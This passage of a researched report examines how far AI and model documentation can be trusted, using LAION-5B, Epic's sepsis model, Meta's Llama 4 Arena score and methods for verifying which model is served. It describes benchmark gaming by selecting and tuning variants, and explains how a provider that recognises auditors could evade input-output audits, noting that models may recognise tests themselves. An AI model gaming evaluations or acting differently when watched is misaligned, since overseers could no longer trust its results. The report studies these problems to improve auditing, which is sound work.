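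The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) had obtained about 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, plus Thiel's list. It found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008, and removed them without opening any. Many of the links were probably dead by then. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but it can only be one for material that these organisations already knew about, because hash lists do not detect abuse images that nobody has reported.

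Removing only those links would have let anyone find the abuse material by comparing the old and new versions. LAION therefore hid them by removing millions of harmless links as well. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million pairs with very high unsafe scores and suspicious captions. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million, including most sexual images of any kind.

### Whether LAION had looked

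Anyone who relies on a datasheet or model card assumes, first of all, that the developer inspected the data or model it describes. LAION did inspect its data, using a filter built from CLIP, and the datasheet is mostly an honest account of what LAION knew. But inspections vary widely in effort, and LAION had no figure for how many illegal images the filter missed. That figure would have been hard to get, because possessing a test collection of such images is itself a crime in most countries.

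Better tools existed. LAION had computed hashes for all the images in early 2023 to prevent tampering with the dataset, and in 2024 it matched them against hash lists of known abuse images. LAION's own classifier had also scored the overwhelming majority of the abuse images above 0.99 for sexual content. They stayed in the dataset because the separate check for children failed and LAION's policy was to tag other sexual images instead of deleting them. An auditor reading the datasheet could usefully have asked how LAION had tested that check and whether it had used the hash lists.

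Anyone could ask such questions of LAION, and Thiel could answer them himself, because the data were open. Schuhmann and colleagues had argued for openness because outsiders can't trace a model's bad behaviour to its causes when a company keeps its training data closed. The developers of the leading models now publish neither their data nor a list of links. The discovery of abuse material in LAION-5B therefore doesn't show that the set was unusually dirty. A closed set scraped from the same web with the same filters would probably contain similar links, but outsiders couldn't search it. But openness also gave everyone who downloaded LAION-5B links to illegal images.

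### From training data to behaviour

Even if LAION's datasheet had listed every harmful image, a reader could not have worked out from it what a model trained on the data would do.

Developers rarely use a whole dataset. Stable Diffusion's makers used subsets chosen for English captions, high resolution and a predicted score for beauty. Developers' choices also determine, sometimes by accident, how often a model is trained on each item. Nearly 30% of the pairs in the English part of LAION-5B are duplicates, according to earlier work that Birhane and colleagues cite, and a model is more likely to memorise an image that is repeated many times in training. The kind of model matters too. The same datasheet covers the LAION data used to train both image generators and copies of CLIP, which can match pictures with captions but can't generate images.

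A model can also gain abilities by combining what it learns from different images. The Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit group, describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a uniquely high risk for generating abuse images, both because its training data contained abuse material and because it contained sexual images of adults alongside innocent pictures of children. A model might learn to combine the latter two even if every image in its training set were legal. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel's group thought the abuse images were probably influencing what models could produce, but finding them in the data does not establish how much they contributed. Deleting 2,236 links may therefore change a model's abilities less than deleting most of the sexual images, which LAION did for its research-safe version.

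A description of a model's original training data doesn't cover changes made after the first round of training. Some offenders train Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on abuse images, using small add-on files that adjust its weights. Companies that make chatbots train them further to refuse harmful requests, and add filters around the finished product.

LAION's experiments show that a model's behaviour is hard to predict even for people who have its training data. Schuhmann and colleagues trained a copy of OpenAI's largest public CLIP model on LAION-400M, which is as large as the private dataset OpenAI had used. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the copy scored 72.8% and the original 75.6%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older model had misclassified them, the copy scored 46.5% and the original 70.8%, a 24-point gap for which the team had no explanation.

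A good datasheet is more useful for questions about the data. LAION's establishes where the pairs came from and when LAION collected them. On consent, it reports that LAION relied on websites' standard instructions to automated crawlers and notified nobody. It also helps a reader guess where a model trained on them will be weak, because more than a third of the pairs are in English and no other language makes up more than a few percent.

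A datasheet can also disclose possible overlap between the training data and the tests. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that LAION-5B might contain images from common tests, because both include images from the web. They thought ObjectNet was probably not affected, because its makers had paid people to take new photographs at home. With an open dataset, a sceptic can check by searching for the test images.

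### Summaries of closed data

Legislators in the European Union and California now require developers to publish information about training data that outsiders can't inspect. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must name large public datasets, broadly describe licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the most heavily scraped web domains (the top 10% by volume, with a shorter list for small companies). They must also state what they did to keep illegal content out, a question missing from LAION's datasheet.

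A company that trained on LAION-5B would have to name it in the summary, and outsiders could then examine it as Thiel did. The summary helps much less with data that a company scrapes itself. The abuse images in LAION-5B came partly from mainstream social media and popular adult sites, so a list of domains would have looked unremarkable. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies.

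California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 disclosure topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, copyright and licensing, personal information, cleaning, collection dates and the use of synthetic data. Illegal content is not one of the topics, although a developer might mention it under cleaning.

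The law requires a "high-level summary", and companies have published no more than that. OpenAI sorts its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. Its disclosure covers its systems collectively, so a reader can't tell which data was used to train which model. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, also names only broad groups. LAION's datasheet, despite its faults, gave the source archive, the filtering thresholds and the code. An illustrator could search LAION-5B for her own drawings, but she couldn't learn from either company's summary whether its models had been trained on them.

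xAI argues that even this much is too much. It has sued California on the grounds that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation, since a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that it wants only factual, high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. At the hearing one of the judges asked where the state's power to demand information would end. California's answer to the trade-secret argument depends on the summaries being vague, so a win for the state may not make them any more informative.

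In another California lawsuit, a proposed class action described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff alleges that xAI uses abusive images generated by Grok to train it further. The allegation is unproven. Thiel could test a similar suspicion about LAION-5B by downloading the links, but xAI's data are closed, so the plaintiff would probably need a court to order the company to hand over its records.

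## The Epic sepsis model: a vendor's reported accuracy and an outside test

A hospital that uses a predictive model can run it on its own patient records and compare the result with the vendor's figure, which readers of an AI company's documents can seldom do. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with a tool that hundreds of American hospitals use to warn of sepsis. They found it much less accurate than its documentation indicated, although the vendor, Epic Systems, had apparently reported its own results correctly.

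### What Epic reported

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors find it hard to recognise sepsis as it develops.

Epic makes the health-record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that runs inside that software and scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies facts from the patient's record (including antibiotic orders) by fixed weights and adds them up. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

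Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic's documentation gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so the model ranked about four in five such pairs correctly on Epic's data. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

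### The test at Michigan Medicine

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an external validation of the model, meaning a test on data from a place or population that the developer did not use. They believed it was the first by independent researchers. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63.

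Michigan Medicine had set its alerts to go off at a score of 6. The study's figures give this breakdown of the stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Four common measures of accuracy come straight from this table.

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged: 843 of 2,552, or 33%. It missed the other 67%.
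- Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis that set off no alert: 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 843 of 6,971, or 12%. Staff would have to check eight patients to find one with sepsis.
- Negative predictive value is the share of stays without an alert that were in fact free of sepsis: 29,775 of 31,484, or 95%. This sounds reassuring, but a model that never raised an alert would have scored 93%, because 93% of the stays had no sepsis.

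Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

### Why the figure did not carry over

Singh told the University of Michigan that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores that came too late.

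A hospital buys such a model to catch sepsis before its staff do, but Epic's test gave the model credit for agreeing with staff who had already noticed it. In terms of the five assumptions, Epic had tested the model and reported the results, but the test did not cover the behaviour buyers cared about.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing matters. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, counting fewer of its predictions each time.

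| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that uses antibiotic orders as an input can then score well by repeating what the doctor already suspects, a problem researchers call label leakage.

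The 0.47 probably makes the model look worse than it was. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay within the period they counted. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many patients without sepsis had far longer to reach a high score by chance. The early cut-off also meant the model had less of the patient's record to use, which the researchers tried to allow for in further analyses. But even if the true figure were somewhat above 0.5, the model would give doctors very little early warning.

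The definition of sepsis alone can change the model's AUC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Its AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. The gap between the highest and lowest AUCs is wider than the range Epic had published for the original model.

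The choice of patients can also change a model's measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, the same model's AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were with people whom the emergency department sent home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. These patients are easy to tell apart from very sick ones, so including them raises the overall AUC. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that introduced model cards, recommends breaking results down by group, which reveals this difference.

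Hospitals also differ in how sick their patients are. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a test of the original model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's reported range. The two lowest were at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis.

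The share of alerts that are right depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis used the model and got the same sensitivity and specificity as Michigan. In 10,000 stays, the model would flag 66 of the 200 sepsis cases and raise 1,666 false alarms. Only 4% of the alerts would be right, compared with 12% in Michigan.

### Epic's reply

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the study did not account for the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. It also said that the study's threshold was rather low, and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch as many possible cases as it could. Doctors and nurses on the wards, it said, would do better with a higher threshold, which produces fewer false alarms.

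The argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients and doesn't depend on any one threshold. The argument about tuning is better, but it means that a hospital can't expect the documented accuracy without further work of its own.

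Epic also objected to the suggestion that the model was secret. Customers' administrators can see the full formula, and Epic's customer website has information on accuracy and training. This correction is fair, but it doesn't help patients or researchers elsewhere. Finally, Epic cited a study at Prisma Health, another hospital group, as evidence that the model saves lives. Even an inaccurate model could save lives if its alerts make staff look again at patients they would otherwise have left alone.

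### Later tests and a revised model

Outside tests of the original model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The 0.83 came from a hospital study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, much as Epic had, which supports Singh's view that Epic's figure was right under its own definition of sepsis. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in Houston and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

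*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside tests of several Epic models.

| Model | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
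| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure was higher every time, by between 0.01 and 0.15. A buyer can therefore expect some drop, but has little way to tell from the vendor's figure alone whether it will be trivial or severe.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses hundreds of small decision trees instead of one weighted sum, which makes it more flexible, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

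| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the researchers' results largely supported the vendor's figure. The AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had acted. They also ran the original model in the background on the same patients, and the new model performed better at every site.

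Some of the rise from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.82 or more comes from differences in the patients and the definition of sepsis, since the original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in this test. The last row of the table also matters. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases, and the model gave no reliable warning for any of them.

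A hospital can't just copy another's threshold. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but the model needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share at Michigan, so a threshold of 37 would have caught less than 60% there.

### The federal model card, and its removal

American regulators have tried to make vendors tell hospitals more. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs the certification programme for health-record software. In December 2023 it finalised a rule, HTI-1, that from January 2025 required developers to show users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supplied with certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical blog, lists what the attributes covered: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended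 use and patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and plans for upkeep. Together they amount to a model card, a term ONC itself used. The rule also required developers to manage the tools' risks.

In December 2025 ONC proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove both duties. It released the final version on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC cut 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria after proposing to cut 34. The final rule still drops the model card requirement, which lapses on 28 December 2026.

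ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the work of producing them discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. When it proposed the rule, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, a figure that covers much more than the model card. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software vendors, welcomed the rule in general terms.

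A large majority of commenters on the model card wanted to keep it. Some replied that a doctor on a night shift was never its main reader. The hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor such tools need it, and they can later compare what the vendor promised with what the tool did. Nonalgorithmic adds that many predictive tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review, and advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts. A large hospital group may be able to insist on that, but a small one has less bargaining power.

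The critics have the better argument about who reads the cards, but the Epic case gives less support to the idea that a card protects patients. A card that gave only the AUC would have misled a buyer just as Epic's information sheet did. A useful card would have had to explain that sepsis was defined by a billing code and its onset by the moment a clinician intervened. Even good information may change little. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and seven months after the source attributes became compulsory. Some may have tested it and been satisfied, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing their own tests.

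### Testing the figure locally

A reported AUC measures how well the model ranked the patients in the vendor's data by risk, under the vendor's definition of the disease. For a hospital's own patients, it is only a forecast, which the hospital has to test.

Such a test doesn't need a very large sample. By a standard approximation, 200 sepsis cases among 3,000 stays would be enough to estimate an AUC of 0.65 to within about 0.04 either way, which would easily distinguish it from Epic's 0.76. Michigan Medicine sees that many patients in about a month. Deciding what to count is harder, because the hospital has to choose a definition of sepsis that matches its purpose and leave out predictions made after staff had acted. It also needs people who can do the analysis, and an editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to pay for them.

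The test at Mass General Brigham is a good example to follow. Dutta and colleagues had the software score every patient for more than five months without showing the results to clinicians. A fair test is harder once staff can see the alerts, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help determine whether the patient counts as having had sepsis.

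## Llama 4 on the Chatbot Arena: whether the tested model is the released one

Readers of a chatbot's scores can't be sure that the model tested is the one released. In April 2025 Meta advertised its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a Chatbot Arena score that belonged to a different version from the one it released. Epic and its critics, by contrast, were measuring the same model, though they disagreed about how to measure sepsis.

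### What Meta submitted

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as an academic project called LMSYS, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The site uses a formula to convert the votes into ratings, so that the gap between two models' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

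Meta released Maverick on 5 April. The announcement, quoted in software developer Simon Willison's blog post *llama 4*, credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417. That put it second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that its answers lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of those on the Arena.

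LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

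According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many variants and had optimised this one for chat. The headline is harsher than the facts in the article. Meta had labelled the variant experimental on the site and in its announcement, and heise notes that no rule specifically forbade customised versions. But the label did not indicate how differently the released model would behave, and many readers took the second-place ranking to be Maverick's.

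The Arena's March 2024 policy already limited the public leaderboard to models that third parties could use through downloaded weights, an API or a public service (LMSYS, 2024). Since September 2025, its operators have tagged scores earned before a model's release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's updated rules of April 2026 require a company that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the model isn't public within two weeks, or turns out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

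These rules would have kept Meta's score of 1417 off the leaderboard or led to its early removal. They still depend on someone noticing a difference between the tested and released models. This was easy with Maverick because the two versions wrote so differently and anyone could download the released one.

### Publishing the best of 27

The experimental Maverick was probably one of many candidates. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Arena battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing anonymously. They found 27 from Meta (all in the run-up to Llama 4), 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that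 handle images.

A provider could see each variant's score privately, release the variant it liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. Even if all the variants are equally good, the best score will tend to be too high. Suppose a company tests three copies of a model that deserves a rating of 1200, and luck in the voting moves each score up or down by 10 points with equal probability. A single copy's score would average 1200. The best of the three scores will be 1210 unless all three copies are unlucky, which happens one time in eight, so the best score averages 1207.5.

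The gain grows with the number of variants, but more and more slowly. The table assumes that every variant has a true rating of 1200 and that the voting error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Variants tested | Average score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 5 | 1212 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |

In practice the variants differ, so some of the winner's lead is real. If their true ratings also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of the 27 would score about 28 points above the average variant, and about 14 of those points would reflect a better model. Choosing a better model is ordinary product development, but the other 14 points would be luck, and a reader who sees one score and doesn't know how many variants were tested can't correct for it.

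Singh and colleagues tested on the Arena itself whether submitting several variants and keeping the best score helps. They submitted two identical copies of a small image model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The paper therefore gives better evidence that selection helps than of how much it helps.

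Private testing also gives a company more Arena questions that it can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A variant can therefore earn a higher rating by suiting the Arena's voters, without being much better at anything else.

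Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and began looking into it after finding that one of its own models appeared less often than rivals'. The Arena's operator, LMArena, objected to the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that any provider could test several variants if there was capacity, and that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. According to The Decoder, LMArena also denied that submitting more variants automatically gives a provider an advantage, and stressed that the rankings included only the model a company finally released.

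That last point is a weaker answer than it seems, because releasing the winner is how the inflated score gets published. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first reply didn't address this problem, and added that hiding the other scores deprives the public of information about how well companies build models. Fresh votes after release are a better answer. As they accumulate, the luck averages out and the model's rating falls towards its true level, so the "preliminary" tag deals with much of the statistical problem. The tag doesn't help when a model is tuned to the voters' taste, since the new voters like the same things.

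Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every variant's score and to cap private tests, for example at three variants per provider at a time. LMArena's 2025 policy still let companies test several variants privately, subject to capacity.

### What a score is a score of

The third assumption, that the tested model is the one in use, did not hold for Maverick's score because Meta had tested a different version. It can also fail with a new system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before the user's text), sampling setting or safeguard. A company can change most of these overnight without renaming the product.

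Sampling settings are the easiest to overlook. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in 200 tries at the temperature customers use. If a million customers asked that question, about 5,000 would get the dangerous answer, but a developer testing at zero might never see it, however often they repeated the test.

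Companies that host other developers' models may alter them for their own reasons, for example by quantising the weights (storing them with fewer digits) to save money, or by adding a watermark that marks the text as machine-made.

### Comparing the answers

Outsiders can sometimes detect such a change from the answers alone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for checking whether a hosting company is serving the model it names. The tester runs a trusted copy of the model, sends it and the hosting company the same prompts with the same settings, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.

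Sampling is random, so two copies of the same model will rarely produce identical text, and the test therefore compares whole collections of answers. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). It then adds the average similarity among the trusted answers to the average among the hosted answers, and subtracts twice the average between the two groups. The result should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model. To find out how far from zero it could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate each time.

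Gao and colleagues tried the test on models with known alterations, using 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages as prompts and asking for continuations of up to 50 tokens. With about 10 continuations per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test caught quantisation and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It usually caught models trained further on just 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code, unlike the Wikipedia prompts. It detected the mildest quantisation much less often.

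They then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. The test flagged 11, whereas a 5% false alarm rate would have produced one or two flags if all 31 had been faithful. Some hosted versions were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. A score for Meta's weights therefore can't be taken as a score for those services, though they aren't necessarily worse, since a difference in wording may be harmless.

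*Model Equality Testing* works best when the weights are public. With a closed model, a tester has no trusted copy, so they must compare the service's answers with those the company itself gives at another time or through another channel. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test this way on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. One reseller's answers, sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, differed statistically from those of the official models on mathematics and science tests. The paper warns that passing doesn't certify a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

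An outside evaluator who examines a closed model before release could use the same approach. The evaluator could save a few hundred answers to ordinary prompts and later check whether the public version gives similar ones. The comparison might also detect that the company had put the released model behind different instructions or filters, but it would not show whether the model, the instructions or the filters had changed.

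### When the company recognises the auditor

All these comparisons assume the company treats the tester like any other customer. If it can recognise the tester's requests, it can pass any audit that relies only on inputs and outputs.

The argument is simple. Suppose a company has a careful model and a cheap one, and sends every request that it recognises as an auditor's to the careful model. The auditor then receives exactly the answers that would come from a company using the careful model for everybody. Since the two companies produce the same evidence, no statistical method can distinguish them, and asking more questions doesn't help. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Their software recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted, and researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. (A language model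 may also recognise a test by itself, without any help from the company.)

For this to work, the company has to recognise an auditor's questions very reliably. Suppose the cheap model gives an unacceptable answer to 5% of an auditor's 1,000 questions. If the company recognises 99% of the questions, about 10 reach the cheap model, and the auditor has a 61% chance of seeing no unacceptable answers. If it recognises only 90%, about 100 reach the cheap model and the chance drops below 1%.

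Auditors therefore benefit from secrecy. A company is less likely to recognise auditors who use ordinary accounts and payment methods and spread their questions over several weeks. If the questions were a random sample of what real customers ask, the company couldn't pick them out by their content. But many of the most important tests, such as asking for help with a nerve agent, look nothing like ordinary traffic. Assessors who negotiate special access also lose much of their secrecy, because the company usually knows who is testing and when.

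An auditor can also use private knowledge to detect altered answers. Suppose a bank's lending model favours men, but the bank approves more women when it recognises an auditor's test applications. If some of those applications copy real ones for which the auditor has the bank's actual decisions, any answers the bank alters on them will contradict the records. This limits how much fairer the bank can make its model look without being caught. The records have to stay secret, because a bank that knew which cases the auditor held could answer those truthfully and cheat on the rest. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a set of answers that the auditor had secretly collected from the public product before the audit began.

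### Proving which model ran

A cooperative company could let outsiders verify its model without handing over the weights. It would first publish a commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from the weights that it could not later match to different weights. For each answer, it would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets anyone check, without learning the weights, that the committed weights produced the answer.

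South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed applying this to test results. The developer runs a model on a test set, proves that the model produced each output, and combines the proofs into a certificate showing that a model with those fixed, private weights reached the stated score. If customers later receive proofs tied to the same fingerprint, they know they are using the model that was tested.

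For large language models, the obstacle has been the time a proof takes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that an earlier proof system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of output from Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a much faster prototype, FlashProve, which researchers from Anthropic and several universities and companies released in November 2026. They also tested it on Maverick, this time using the public weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, lists the resources it required.

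| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 to 94 times as much |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

At these speeds, a developer could use one chip to prove its results on a short-answer test of 1,000 questions, at 1,024 tokens each, in just over two and a half hours. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes, and an outsider could check them all in under five hours.

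Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but spot checks might be enough. FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has answered, so customers could demand proofs for a random sample of requests. Proving one request in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% to the computing bill. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company would have to choose a model before it knew which answers it would have to prove, so it could no longer protect itself by recognising an official auditor.

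FlashProve isn't ready for this. Razzaq (2026) points out in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. A test in which a model works on a software project can run to hundreds of thousands. Razzaq also notes that the trial used weights compressed to 4 bits, so a company that serves the model at higher precision would need a proof for that version. The team has formally proved that its protocol is sound, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match.

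Methods that need less computation require more trust. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes compact fingerprints of a model's activations, which can reveal a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. Checking a fingerprint requires running the same model again. This is easy when the weights are public, but with a closed model only an evaluator who has been given the weights could do it.

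Another method, often called an attested audit, uses secure hardware. The company loads its weights and the auditor loads the test questions into a protected area of a chip that neither can read. The chip runs the test and signs a record containing the score and fingerprints of the model, the questions and the software. The test runs at close to normal speed, and it can keep the questions secret from the company and the weights secret from the auditor.

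The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defences against tampering. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chips protect against, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the software company noze. This exclusion matters when the company under audit owns the building where the chips are. The post adds that a log is the best evidence a company can currently show an auditor from its everyday operations.

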